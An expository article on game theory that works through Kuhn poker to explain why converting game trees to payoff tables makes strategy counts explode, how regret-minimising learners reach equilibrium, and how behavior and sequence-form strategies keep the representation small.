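# Extensive-form and normal-form games: why sequential play makes the number of strategies exponential, and how learning algorithms cope

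## What are the two ways of writing down a game, and what does it mean to learn in one?

In game theory, a game is a situation where several players make choices and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Game theorists write games down in two standard ways. The *extensive form* is a tree of moves that records who acts when, what each player knows at that moment, and what everyone earns at the end. The *normal form* is a table of payoffs. For two players, it has a row for each complete strategy of one player and a column for each complete strategy of the other, and each additional player adds a dimension. Any finite tree converts into a table, but the table can be exponentially larger than the tree.

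That difference in size has shaped research on learning in games, the study of how players can improve by playing each other repeatedly. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, describe two separate lines of work. In their account, new results tended to come first for tables, and researchers who studied trees, especially poker, often had to catch up.

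### A game as a tree

In 1950, when full poker was far too large to analyze, the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced it to two players, three cards and a single bet in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. This game, now called Kuhn poker, is still the standard teaching example.

The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, which the other player does not see. The third card stays out of play. Player 1 then either checks, which means passing without a bet, or bets one more chip. After a bet, Player 2 can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet. After a check, Player 2 can also check, which ends the betting, or bet, in which case Player 1 must fold or call. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the higher card wins. The winner takes one chip from the loser if nobody bet, and two if a bet was called.

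The *game tree* is the tree of all possible courses of play, and its size is its number of nodes. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Gabriele Farina (2024) draws the game tree for Kuhn poker with a chance node at the top, where a fictitious player called "chance" or "nature" picks one of the six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. The same betting tree follows every deal, and play can go through it in five ways: check and check; check, bet and fold; check, bet and call; bet and fold; bet and call. Six deals times five courses of betting make 30 terminal nodes, each with a payoff for both players. Each player also has 12 nodes at which to act, so the tree has 55 nodes in total, including the chance node.

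A tree alone would describe a game played with the cards face up. Suppose Player 1 holds the Queen. Player 2 may have the Jack or the King, and these are two different nodes, but Player 1 cannot tell which one the game has reached and must act the same way at both. An *information set* is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. All nodes in the set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish them. Player 1 has six information sets in Kuhn poker, one for each card at the opening and one for each card after checking and facing a bet. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet. Each of the twelve contains two nodes. For the player to move, an information set is a *decision point*, where they must choose an action based on what they know.

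The information sets can change while the moves stay the same, as Farina shows with three variants of the rules. If the dealer also shows Player 1 the opponent's card, Player 1's twelve nodes form twelve information sets of one node each. If Player 2 may not look at her own card, she has two information sets of six nodes each, one after a check and one after a bet. If Player 1 may look at his card only after checking, his six opening nodes form one information set.

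A game has *perfect information* when every information set contains a single node, as in chess, where both players see the whole board. Otherwise it has *imperfect information*, as in Kuhn poker. A player has *perfect recall* if they never forget what they knew or did. Formally, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same information sets of their own, and taken the same actions there, on the paths from the root to both nodes. Kuhn poker meets this condition. It would fail if Player 1 forgot their card between checking and answering a bet, because the three information sets for Jack, Queen and King at the first decision would then lead to a single one at the second. A bridge partnership treated as one player also violates the condition, since one partner does not know what the other holds. Solving a game without perfect recall can be intractable,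 and most work on learning in trees assumes perfect recall.

Kuhn gave the general definition of the extensive form, including information sets, in a 1953 paper. He extended a definition that John von Neumann published in 1928.

### From the tree to the table

A normal-form game has fewer parts than an extensive-form game. Farina's *Setting and equilibria* defines it by a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. All players choose once, at the same time. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, can be written as a payoff table with three rows for one player's actions and three columns for the other's.

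In poker, by contrast, the players take turns and respond to each other. Von Neumann handled this by having the players make all their decisions in advance. A *full strategy* names one action at every decision point a player has, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Once both players have written down a full strategy, a referee could deal the cards and play out the hand without consulting them. Each player therefore makes a single choice, simultaneously with the other. The full strategies become the rows and columns of a table, and each entry is the payoff that a pair of strategies produces, averaged over the moves of chance.

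One entry for Kuhn poker shows how this works. Suppose Player 1 bets with a Jack or a King, but checks with a Queen and folds if Player 2 then bets. Suppose Player 2 bets or calls with a King, and checks or folds with a Jack or a Queen. The six deals then run as follows.

| Player 1 holds | Player 2 holds | Course of play | Payoff to Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet, fold | +1 |
| Jack | King | bet, call | −2 |
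| Queen | Jack | check, check | +1 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | bet, fold | +1 |
| King | Queen | bet, fold | +1 |

The payoffs add up to 1 and each deal has probability 1/6, so the entry in the table is 1/6 of a chip. Bluffing with the Jack helps Player 1 because this Player 2 folds a Queen when facing a bet.

Kuhn set up the whole table this way, except that he left Player 1's second choice blank wherever the first choice was a bet, because a Player 1 who bets never acts again in that hand. (A strategy with such blanks is called a *plan*, or reduced normal-form strategy.) This gave 27 rows and 64 columns, which he called "unwieldy". He then removed strategies that some other strategy matches or beats whatever the opponent does, such as those that fold a King to a bet. That left a table of eight rows and four columns, which he could solve by hand.

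Writing a game tree as a table hides the order of moves. But, as Farina notes, it also lets us apply to trees every concept and method that game theorists have developed for tables, including equilibrium.

### Equilibrium

A poker player who always does the same thing with the same card is easy to predict, so good players randomize. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over the rows of the table (or over the columns, for the other player), and players who use mixed strategies compare them by expected payoff. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of one mixed strategy per player such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one.

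In a *zero-sum* game the players' payoffs always sum to zero, so when there are two players, one wins what the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy has the best worst-case expected payoff, and every equilibrium gives Player 1 the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. Kuhn found that the value of his game is −1/18, which means that at equilibrium Player 1, who acts first, loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

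Kuhn's solution includes bluffing. Player 2 should bet with a Jack one time in three after a check, and call with a Queen one time in three after a bet. Player 1 can bet with a Jack with any probability *α* from 0 to 1/3, but must then bet with a King with probability 3*α* and call with a Queen with probability *α* + 1/3. The three-to-one ratio of King bets to Jack bets means that Player 2, holding a Queen, can't gain by choosing to call rather than fold, or the reverse. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average of −1, and folding also loses exactly 1. Kuhn was struck by how much shorter the solution became when he wrote it as probabilities of single actions. Written as mixtures over rows of the table, Player 1's solutions had filled a five-dimensional space.

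Outside two-player zero-sum games the picture is less tidy. A game can have several Nash equilibria with quite different payoffs, and Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria*, point out that even finding one is computationally intractable in general, so nobody should expect simple learning rules to arrive there. What such rules do reach is a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on one another. Imagine a trusted mediator who draws a combination of strategies *a* from a joint distribution *μ* and tells each player their part. The distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by abandoning the mediator in advance for one fixed strategy, that is, if for every player *i* and every fixed strategy $a_i'$

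$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})],$$

where $u_i$ is player *i*'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for what the mediator tells everybody else.

Anagnostides and colleagues illustrate the idea with two drivers who approach the same crossing. A driver who stops gets 0. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops, but if both go, they crash and each gets −5. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver always yields to the other, which is unfair. In the third, both stop with probability 5/6, sometimes crash, and earn 0 on average. A traffic light that gives each driver the right of way half the time does better, with both averaging 1/2. A driver who ignored the light and always went would average −2, and one who always stopped would get 0, so neither gains by ignoring it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, one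 in which the players randomize independently.

### Learning by repeated play

An equilibrium is a static fact about all the players together, whereas each player learns over time by looking only at their own results. In *Perspectives on learning in games*, Farina (2024) finds it remarkable that equilibrium emerges from this kind of learning, and adds that learning methods are typically the fastest way to compute good solutions of large games.

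In the usual model of learning in a game, a learner has *K* options and plays for *T* rounds. In each round *t*, the learner chooses a probability distribution $x_t$ over the options, then sees a vector $u_t$ that lists what each option would have earned given what the other players did. The learner collects the expected payoff $\langle u_t, x_t\rangle = \sum_a u_t(a)\,x_t(a)$. The model makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from, so the opponents may be learners too, or they may be trying to make the learner's payoff as low as possible.

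Total earnings are a poor measure of success in this setting, because a hostile opponent can keep them low whatever the learner does. The standard measure is *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the learner did:

$$R_T \;=\; \max_{a}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle u_t, x_t\rangle .$$

A learner counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than *T* for any sequence of payoffs, so that its regret per round shrinks to zero.

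Always playing the option that has earned the most so far, called following the leader, does not achieve this. Farina's *Learning in games* gives a counterexample with two options. In round 1 they pay 0 and 1/2. After that they pay 1 and 0 in every even round, and 0 and 1 in every odd round. A learner who starts with option 1 and then follows the leader earns 0 in every round, while sticking with either option would have earned about *T*/2 over *T* rounds.

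The trouble is the jumping from one option to the other, and a smoother rule avoids it. *Multiplicative weights* starts by giving every option the weight 1. After each round it multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of that option's latest payoff, and the learner plays options in proportion to their weights:

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,e^{\eta\,u_t(a)}, \qquad x_t(a) = \frac{w_t(a)}{\sum_b w_t(b)} .$$

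The learning rate *η* sets how fast the learner reacts. In the counterexample, the running totals of the two options never differ by more than 1/2, so with a small *η* the learner stays close to an even split and earns close to 1/2 per round.

The regret bound takes only a few lines. Let all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and let *η* be at most 1. For any number *z* between −1 and 1, $e^z \le 1+z+z^2$, and from this it follows that the total weight grows in round *t* by a factor of at most $e^{\eta\langle u_t,x_t\rangle+\eta^2}$. The total starts at *K*. After *T* rounds it is therefore at most $K\,e^{\eta\sum_t\langle u_t,x_t\rangle+\eta^2T}$. The weight of the best option $a^*$ is $e^{\eta\sum_t u_t(a^*)}$, and one weight cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and dividing by *η* gives

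$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\eta} + \eta\,T .$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{\log K/T}$ the right-hand side equals $2\sqrt{T\log K}$, so regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$. Player 2 in Kuhn poker has 64 columns to choose from, so after 10,000 rounds the regret is at most about 0.04 per round, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1.

The number of options enters the proof only as the starting total, and the bound depends on its logarithm, so squaring the number of options multiplies the bound by only √2. Not every learning rule has a bound that grows this slowly with the number of options. For regret matching, a popular rule that plays each option in proportion to its positive regret so far, the bound is of order $\sqrt{TK}$, although Farina remarks that regret matching tends to do better in practice.

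What does low regret have to do with equilibrium? Take a two-player zero-sum game with payoff table *U*, so that Player 1 receives $x^\top U y$ when the players use the mixed strategies *x* and *y*, and Player 2 receives the negative of that. Let both players learn over *T* rounds, and write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the strategies they used. Their regrets are

$$R^1_T = \max_x \sum_t x^\top U y_t - \sum_t x_t^\top U y_t, \qquad R^2_T = \sum_t x_t^\top U y_t - \min_y \sum_t x_t^\top U y .$$

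In the sum of the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Dividing by *T* leaves

$$\frac{R^1_T+R^2_T}{T} \;=\; \max_x\, x^\top U\bar y \;-\; \min_y\, \bar x^\top U y .$$

The right-hand side is the most Player 1 could earn against $\bar y$ minus the least Player 1 could earn with $\bar x$. Since $\bar x^\top U\bar y$ lies between these two numbers, neither player can gain more than their difference by switching strategies alone. If both players have low regret, their average strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Farina, in *Learning in games*, calls this a well-known folk theorem. If both players use multiplicative weights, on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring the possible gain below any target $\varepsilon$.

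With more players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, a similar argument leads to coarse correlated equilibrium. Here the average is taken over the players' joint behavior in each round, as if a mediator picked a past round at random and had everyone repeat what they did in it. The most a player can gain by ignoring the mediator and playing one fixed strategy is exactly that player's regret divided by the number of rounds, *T*. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this result for any number of players. In both cases the guarantee applies only to averages, and the players' final-round strategies may still be far from any equilibrium.

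None of this depends on where the table came from, so in principle it applies to poker as well as rock-paper-scissors, and the logarithm keeps the number of rounds reasonable even for an enormous table. But multiplicative weights, as written, stores and updates a weight for each of the *K* options in every round, and when the table comes from a game tree, that means one weight for every full strategy.

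## Why does the number of strategies grow exponentially?

A full strategy specifies an action at every one of a player's decision points, and the player can combine these choices in any way. The number of full strategies is therefore the product of the numbers of actions at those points. If every decision point offers two actions, each additional point doubles the number of strategies. In Kuhn poker, each player has six decision points with two actions each, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 full strategies.

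Some strategies are duplicates because they differ only in choices that the player's own earlier moves rule out. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) describes such choices as irrelevant information. Dropping them turns full strategies into plans, which are fewer but still grow exponentially in number in most games.

### How to count plans

Plans are easiest to count from one player's side of the game, which Farina draws as a separate tree called the player's *decision tree*. It contains decision points and *observation points*, where the player learns something but does not choose. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 starts at an observation point, where he sees his card. Each card leads to a decision point. If he checks, he reaches another observation point, where he sees Player 2's reply. If she bets, he reaches his second decision point.

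The count starts at the ends of the decision tree and works back to the root. Where the player has nothing left to choose, there is one plan. At a decision point we add up the counts for the different actions, because a plan takes only one of them. At an observation point we multiply the counts for the different signals, because the player cannot know which signal will come and the plan needs a continuation for each. In symbols,

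$$N_j=\sum_{a} N_{ja}, \qquad N_k=\prod_{s} N_{ks},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of plans from decision point *j* onward, $N_{ja}$ is the number that remain after action *a*, and $N_{ks}$ is the number that remain after signal *s* at observation point *k*. Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, state the same rule as a lemma.

In a small game from Farina's lecture notes, Player 1 first chooses action 1 or action 2, and then Player 2 makes one of two moves. After action 1, Player 1 sees Player 2's move and chooses between two actions in either case. After action 2, he does not see Player 2's move and chooses among three actions. Action 1 therefore allows 2 × 2 = 4 plans and action 2 allows 3, and Farina lists all seven. The number of full strategies is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24.

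In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has three options with each card: to bet, to check and then fold to a bet, or to check and then call a bet. With three cards, he has 3³ = 27 plans. Player 2 needs a response to a check and a response to a bet with each card, which gives four combinations per card and 4³ = 64 plans. She has just as many full strategies, because she acts only once in a hand and so none of her choices can rule out another. These numbers match the numbers of rows and columns in Kuhn's table.

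The number of *sequences* grows much more slowly than the number of strategies. A sequence is a decision point together with an action there, and it represents all the player's own moves up to and including that action. The *empty sequence* represents not having moved yet. Each player in Kuhn poker has 12 non-empty sequences, two for each decision point, and Player 1 in Farina's small game has nine. We count non-empty sequences by adding the numbers of actions at the decision points, rather than multiplying them as we do for full strategies.

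### Four rounds with two actions and two signals

These counts can differ much more in games larger than Kuhn poker. For example, suppose a player acts in four rounds, choosing between two actions in each round and seeing one of two signals after each action. Every decision point then leads to four in the next round, one for each combination of action and signal. She has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 decision points and, with two actions at each, 170 non-empty sequences.

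Her full strategies number 2⁸⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁵. For the plans, let $N_d$ be the number in a tree with *d* rounds. In the last round she just picks one of two actions, so $N_1=2$. With more rounds, each of the two first actions leads to two possible signals, and each signal leads to a tree with *d* − 1 rounds. We multiply over the signals and add over the actions:

$$N_d = N_{d-1}^2+N_{d-1}^2 = 2N_{d-1}^2 .$$

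If $N_{d-1}$ is 2 to some power, then $N_d$ is 2 to twice that power plus one. Starting from 1, the powers are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which gives

$$N_d = 2^{\,2^d-1}.$$

With four rounds that is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans.

| Rounds | Decision points | Non-empty sequences | Plans | Full strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 4 | 85 | 170 | 32,768 | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
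| 5 | 341 | 682 | about 2 × 10⁹ | about 4 × 10¹⁰² |

The exponent 15 is the number of choices that one plan has to specify. The plan fixes the player's own actions, so only the signals can vary, and there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 possible signal histories before the first, second, third and fourth decisions. The plan rules out the other 70 decision points. Research on team planning counts plans the same way. For *A* actions and *S* signals per round, *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the number of plans for one team member over *d* rounds as $A^{(S^d-1)/(S-1)}$, which is "doubly exponential" in *d*.

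The growth looks less extreme relative to the size of the tree, which also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In this example, a tree with *n* decision points has $2^{\sqrt{3n+1}-1}$ plans and $2^n$ full strategies. *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) reports a similar pattern for its test games, which had on the order of $2^{\sqrt n}$ plans for *n* tree nodes, compared with $2^n$ full strategies. Dropping the irrelevant choices greatly reduced the number of strategies, but the paper still describes the result as an "explosion" in size.

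### Which part of the game causes the growth?

The number of plans grows this quickly because the player sees signals between her moves, not just because she moves many times. If the player in the four-round example saw no signals, her decision tree would contain only decision points. We would then only add when counting plans, so the number of plans would equal the number of leaves, which is 16. Each plan would be a list of four actions. There would still be 2¹⁵ full strategies, because the tree would have 15 decision points, but almost all of them would be duplicates. Adding the two signals after each action raises the number of plans from 16 to 32,768.

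Even a player who moves only once can have exponentially many plans if she observes something first. A player who sees one of *k* signals and then picks one of two actions has $2^k$ plans. Player 2 in Kuhn poker has six such signals, one for each combination of her card and Player 1's action. Suppose we keep the betting rules but use a deck of 52 cards, all of different rank. Nobody moves more often than before, and the game tree has only 23,869 nodes. But Player 1 now has 3⁵² plans, about 6 × 10²⁴, and Player 2 has 4⁵², about 2 × 10³¹.

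The number of strategies grows exponentially because players observe signals, either before the first move or between moves. A player's own moves do not determine which signal she will see, so her strategy must include separate decisions for each one.

Hidden information lowers the number of strategies, so it doesn't cause the exponential growth. It merges nodes into information sets, and a player needs only one choice for each set. Farina's variants of Kuhn poker show this, because they change what a player sees but keep the same 55-node game tree.

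| Player and rules | Decision points | Plans | Full strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, normal rules | 6 | 27 | 64 |
| Player 1 also sees the opponent's card | 12 | 729 | 4,096 |
| Player 1 sees his own card only after checking | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Player 2, normal rules | 6 | 64 | 64 |
| Player 2 never sees her own card | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If all the cards were face up, each player would have 12 decision points and 2¹² = 4,096 full strategies. The face-up game therefore has a much larger payoff table than real Kuhn poker, but it is far easier to solve.

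### Why hidden information still makes games harder

We can solve a game with perfect information by *backward induction*, without listing strategies. We start at the last decisions in the tree. At each one, we find the best action for the player to move and write the resulting payoffs on the node. Then we go up one move and do the same, using the payoffs already written below. At chance nodes, we take the average. We visit each node only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes, regardless of the number of strategies.

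In Kuhn poker with the cards face up, a player who faces a bet calls with the higher card and folds with the lower one. Betting with the higher card therefore wins one chip, the same as checking, while betting with the lower card loses two chips instead of one. So nobody bluffs, and the higher card wins one chip in every deal. Each player holds it in three of the six deals, so the value of the game is 0. Backward induction finds this by visiting 24 decision nodes, while the normal-form table would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

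Now the cards are face down. Player 2 holds a Queen, and Player 1 has bet. This is one of the last decisions in the tree, so backward induction should begin here. Calling wins two chips if Player 1 has a Jack and loses two if he has a King. Folding loses one chip in either case. Player 2 would like to call against the Jack and fold against the King, but can't tell which node has been reached because both are in the same information set.

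Her best choice depends on how likely Player 1 is to have the Jack. If that probability is *p*, calling earns 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 on average, which is better than the −1 from folding when *p* is above 1/4. But *p* depends on how often Player 1 bets with a Jack and with a King, and backward induction has not reached those decisions yet because they are higher up in the tree.

We can't settle Player 1's decisions first either, because they depend on what Player 2 does with her Queen. If she always folds it, Player 1 should bet with every Jack. Player 2 is equally likely to hold a Queen or a King, so the bluff wins one chip half the time and loses two the other half, for an average of −1/2, while checking the Jack would lose one chip. But if Player 1 bets with every Jack and every King, *p* is 1/2 and Player 2 should call with her Queen. If she always calls, a bet with the Jack always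 loses two chips, so Player 1 should stop bluffing. Then *p* is 0 and Player 2 should fold her Queen again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the players have to randomize. In Kuhn's solution, Player 1 bets with a King three times as often as with a Jack, which makes *p* exactly 1/4.

Backward induction needs *subgames*, parts of the tree that we can solve without looking at the rest. A subgame starts at a single node that the player to move can identify, and it contains all or none of each information set. Kuhn poker has no subgame smaller than the whole game, because each of its twelve information sets contains nodes from two different deals.

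*Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, by Miltersen and Sørensen, gives an even simpler game without smaller subgames, called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game at once, or offer Player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2 should guess that it is not, which is right 51 times out of 52. But the game-theory program Gambit returned a Nash equilibrium in which she always guesses that it is. This is a valid equilibrium because Player 1 never makes the offer, so her guess does not affect her payoff. Telling Gambit to solve subgames separately did not help because the game has no smaller subgames to solve.

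Kuhn poker is harder to solve than Guess-the-Ace because the odds at Player 2's information set depend on Player 1's strategy. In Guess-the-Ace the odds come from the shuffle alone, so Player 2 can work out the best answer to an offer without knowing anything about Player 1's strategy. For Kuhn poker, we have to find both players' strategies together. The normal-form table allows this, since each entry evaluates a complete strategy for both players, but the table is exponentially large.

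### How large can the logarithm of N get?

Regret bounds such as the one for multiplicative weights contain the logarithm of the number of options, so log *N* matters as well as *N*, the number of plans. It is much smaller. Let *A* be the largest number of actions at any decision point, and let *m* be the largest number of choices that a single plan has to specify. Then

$$N \le A^m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log N \le m\log A .$$

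Farina and colleagues prove this bound in a slightly looser form, where *m* also counts the empty sequence. It follows from the counting rule. Write $m_j$ for the largest number of choices that a plan specifies from decision point *j* onward, and suppose the bound already holds for all the decision points below *j*. An action at *j* leads to some of these, and we multiply their counts, which means adding the exponents. The choice at *j* itself uses up one of the $m_j$ choices, so the exponents add up to at most $m_j-1$. There are at most *A* actions to sum over, and therefore

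$$N_j \le A\cdot A^{m_j-1}=A^{m_j}.$$

Repeating the step up to the root gives the bound for the whole tree.

A plan specifies at most one choice per decision point, so log *N* is at most the number of decision points in the player's tree times log *A*. It can be much smaller. In the four-round example, the tree has 85 decision points but *m* is only 15, and without the signals *m* would be 4. The bound *Aᵐ* is exact in both cases, giving 2¹⁵ and 2⁴ plans. For Player 1 in Kuhn poker it is a little loose, since *m* is 6 and the bound allows 64 plans where he has 27. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) uses "tree size" to mean *m* with the empty sequence included, not the number of decision points.

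### The numbers in real poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and four betting rounds. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the game's decision points in each round by multiplying the number of card combinations a player can see by the number of betting histories that lead to a decision. The first round has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and 8 such histories, which gives 10,608 decision points. By the last round, a player has seen two private and five public cards, and that round accounts for more than 99 percent of the total.

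The two players together have 319,365,922,522,608 decision points. Many card combinations are strategically identical, for example when they differ only by a swap of suits, and merging them reduces this number to about 1.4 × 10¹³. The game tree, which also distinguishes the cards that a player cannot see, has about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ states.

Every decision point offers at least two actions, so before equivalent cards are merged, a table of full strategies would have more than 2 to the power of 319 trillion entries, a number with about 96 trillion digits. A table of plans would also be unmanageable. The plans that check or call in the first three rounds all reach the last round, where the player may have seen any of about 56 billion card combinations and has at least two options with each. Each player therefore has more than 2 to the power of 56 billion plans. A strategy that stores one probability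 for each action at each decision point is far smaller, though still very large. Johanson calculates that it would fit in 33 terabytes, at one byte per action, once equivalent cards are merged.

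## How can a few numbers describe a mixture over exponentially many strategies?

The 33-terabyte strategy for limit hold'em is a *behavior strategy*, which means the player draws an action at random at each decision point she reaches, independently of her earlier draws. A player with a mixed strategy instead draws one complete plan at random before the game starts and follows it to the end.

Behavior strategies need far fewer numbers. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has six decision points with two actions each, so six probabilities are enough. A mixture over his 27 plans takes 26 numbers, since the last weight follows from the others. With the 52-card deck, a behavior strategy takes 104 numbers and a mixture takes about 6 × 10²⁴. If a player has perfect recall, a behavior strategy can reproduce the effect of any mixture over plans, but this fails for some players without it.

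### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved this in the 1953 paper in which he defined the extensive form. As Farina states the theorem, players in a game with perfect recall can produce the same distributions over terminal nodes with behavior strategies as with mixed strategies. Payoffs depend only on the terminal node, so a player loses nothing by using one kind of strategy instead of the other.

It is easy to convert a behavior strategy into an equivalent mixture over full strategies. The player makes all her random draws before the game and writes down the results, which gives her a full strategy. The probability of each full strategy is the product of the probabilities of its actions. With perfect recall, play never passes through the same decision point twice, so drawing early doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

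For the other direction, start with a mixture over plans. Let $\mu(j)$ be the total weight of the plans that include all the player's own moves leading to decision point *j*, and let $\mu(ja)$ be the weight of those that then play action *a*. The behavior strategy plays *a* at *j* with probability

$$\sigma_j(a)=\frac{\mu(ja)}{\mu(j)},$$

which is how often the mixture plays *a* among the plans that allow *j* to occur. If $\mu(j)=0$, any probabilities will do. Now follow a path through the tree on which the player takes action $a_1$ at $j_1$, then $a_2$ at $j_2$, and so on up to $a_m$ at $j_m$. The behavior strategy makes all these moves with probability

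$$\frac{\mu(j_1a_1)}{\mu(j_1)}\cdot\frac{\mu(j_2a_2)}{\mu(j_2)}\cdots\frac{\mu(j_ma_m)}{\mu(j_m)}=\mu(j_ma_m).$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and $\mu(j_1)=1$ because the player has made no earlier move that could rule out the first decision point. The product therefore equals the total weight of the plans that include all the player's moves on this path, which is the mixture's contribution to the probability of reaching the end of the path.

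The cancellation depends on perfect recall, which means that the player's own earlier moves are the same at every node in an information set *j*. "The moves leading to *j*" therefore has a single meaning.

The information that the behavior strategy loses about the mixture never affects play. Suppose Player 1 in Kuhn poker tosses one coin before the deal. Whatever his card, he bets on heads, and on tails he checks and then folds to a bet. He could instead toss a separate coin for each of the three cards. These are different mixtures, but he holds only one card per hand, so nobody could tell them apart.

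### Why the probabilities of single actions are hard to work with

Behavior strategies solve the storage problem but create a new one when a player acts more than once on the way to a terminal node (Kroer, 2022, *Lecture Note 6*). The probability of reaching that node then contains a product of the player's own probabilities.

Take the deal in which Player 1 holds the King and Player 2 the Jack. Let *c* be the probability that Player 1 checks his King, *k* the probability that he then calls a bet with it, and *b* the probability that Player 2 bets her Jack after a check. Player 1 wins two chips if the betting goes check, bet, call, which adds the term

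$$\tfrac16\cdot 2\cdot c\,b\,k$$

to his expected payoff. He controls both *c* and *k*, and the product *ck* is not concave. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Here *ck* is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so the average is 1/2, but halfway between them it is only 1/4. Nor is it convex, since it is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 1/4 halfway between.

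This matters for learning because low regret leads to equilibrium through the players' average strategies. Suppose Player 1 checks and calls with his King in half of all rounds, and bets it in the other half. In the betting rounds he never has to answer a bet, but his behavior strategy still contains an entry for that case. If that entry is "fold", averaging the probabilities gives a strategy that checks half the time and then folds half the time when facing a bet. Player 1 would sometimes fold the best card in the deck, although he never did so in any of the averaged rounds.

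### The sequence form

A *sequence-form strategy* solves this problem by storing the products themselves. It gives each sequence *ja* a number $x_{ja}$, the product of the player's own action probabilities along the sequence. This product excludes the probabilities of chance events and opponents' actions.

These numbers have to satisfy a few linear equations. The empty sequence has the value 1, since the product of no factors is 1. At each decision point, the player divides the probability with which her own moves lead there among the available actions. If $p_j$ is the *parent sequence* of *j*, meaning her last sequence before *j*, or the empty sequence if she has not yet moved, then

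$$x_\varnothing=1,\qquad \sum_{a}x_{ja}=x_{p_j}\ \text{ for every decision point } j,\qquad x\ge 0.$$

For Player 1 in Kuhn poker, with J, Q and K for the cards, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
x_\varnothing&=1\\
x_{J,\text{bet}}+x_{J,\text{check}}&=x_\varnothing, & x_{J,\text{fold}}+x_{J,\text{call}}&=x_{J,\text{check}}\\
x_{Q,\text{bet}}+x_{Q,\text{check}}&=x_\varnothing, & x_{Q,\text{fold}}+x_{Q,\text{call}}&=x_{Q,\text{check}}\\
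x_{K,\text{bet}}+x_{K,\text{check}}&=x_\varnothing, & x_{K,\text{fold}}+x_{K,\text{call}}&=x_{K,\text{check}}
\end{aligned}$$

The 13 numbers must satisfy seven equations, which leaves six numbers free, as many as in a behavior strategy. The vector is not a probability distribution. Its entries for the six opening sequences add up to 3, because Player 1 needs probabilities that sum to 1 for each card he might receive.

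The set of all vectors that satisfy these constraints is the *strategy polytope*, which Kroer calls a *treeplex*. It is convex, so the average of two sequence-form strategies is also a sequence-form strategy, and it is equivalent to choosing between the two with equal probability. In the example with the King, the two strategies have $x_{K,\text{check}}=x_{K,\text{call}}=1$ and $x_{K,\text{check}}=x_{K,\text{call}}=0$. Their average has 1/2 in both places, which describes a player who checks half the time and always calls afterwards.

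### Converting a mixture and back

Suppose Player 1 mixes over three of his 27 plans:

| Weight | With the Jack | With the Queen | With the King |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | bet | check, then call | bet |
| 1/3 | check, then fold | check, then call | bet |
| 1/2 | check, then fold | check, then fold | check, then call |

To find the value of a sequence, we add up the weights of the plans that contain it. Only the first plan bets with the Jack, so $x_{J,\text{bet}}=1/6$. The first two plans check and call with the Queen, so $x_{Q,\text{call}}=1/6+1/3=1/2$. Doing this for every sequence gives

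| Card | Bet | Check | Fold after checking | Call after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| King | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

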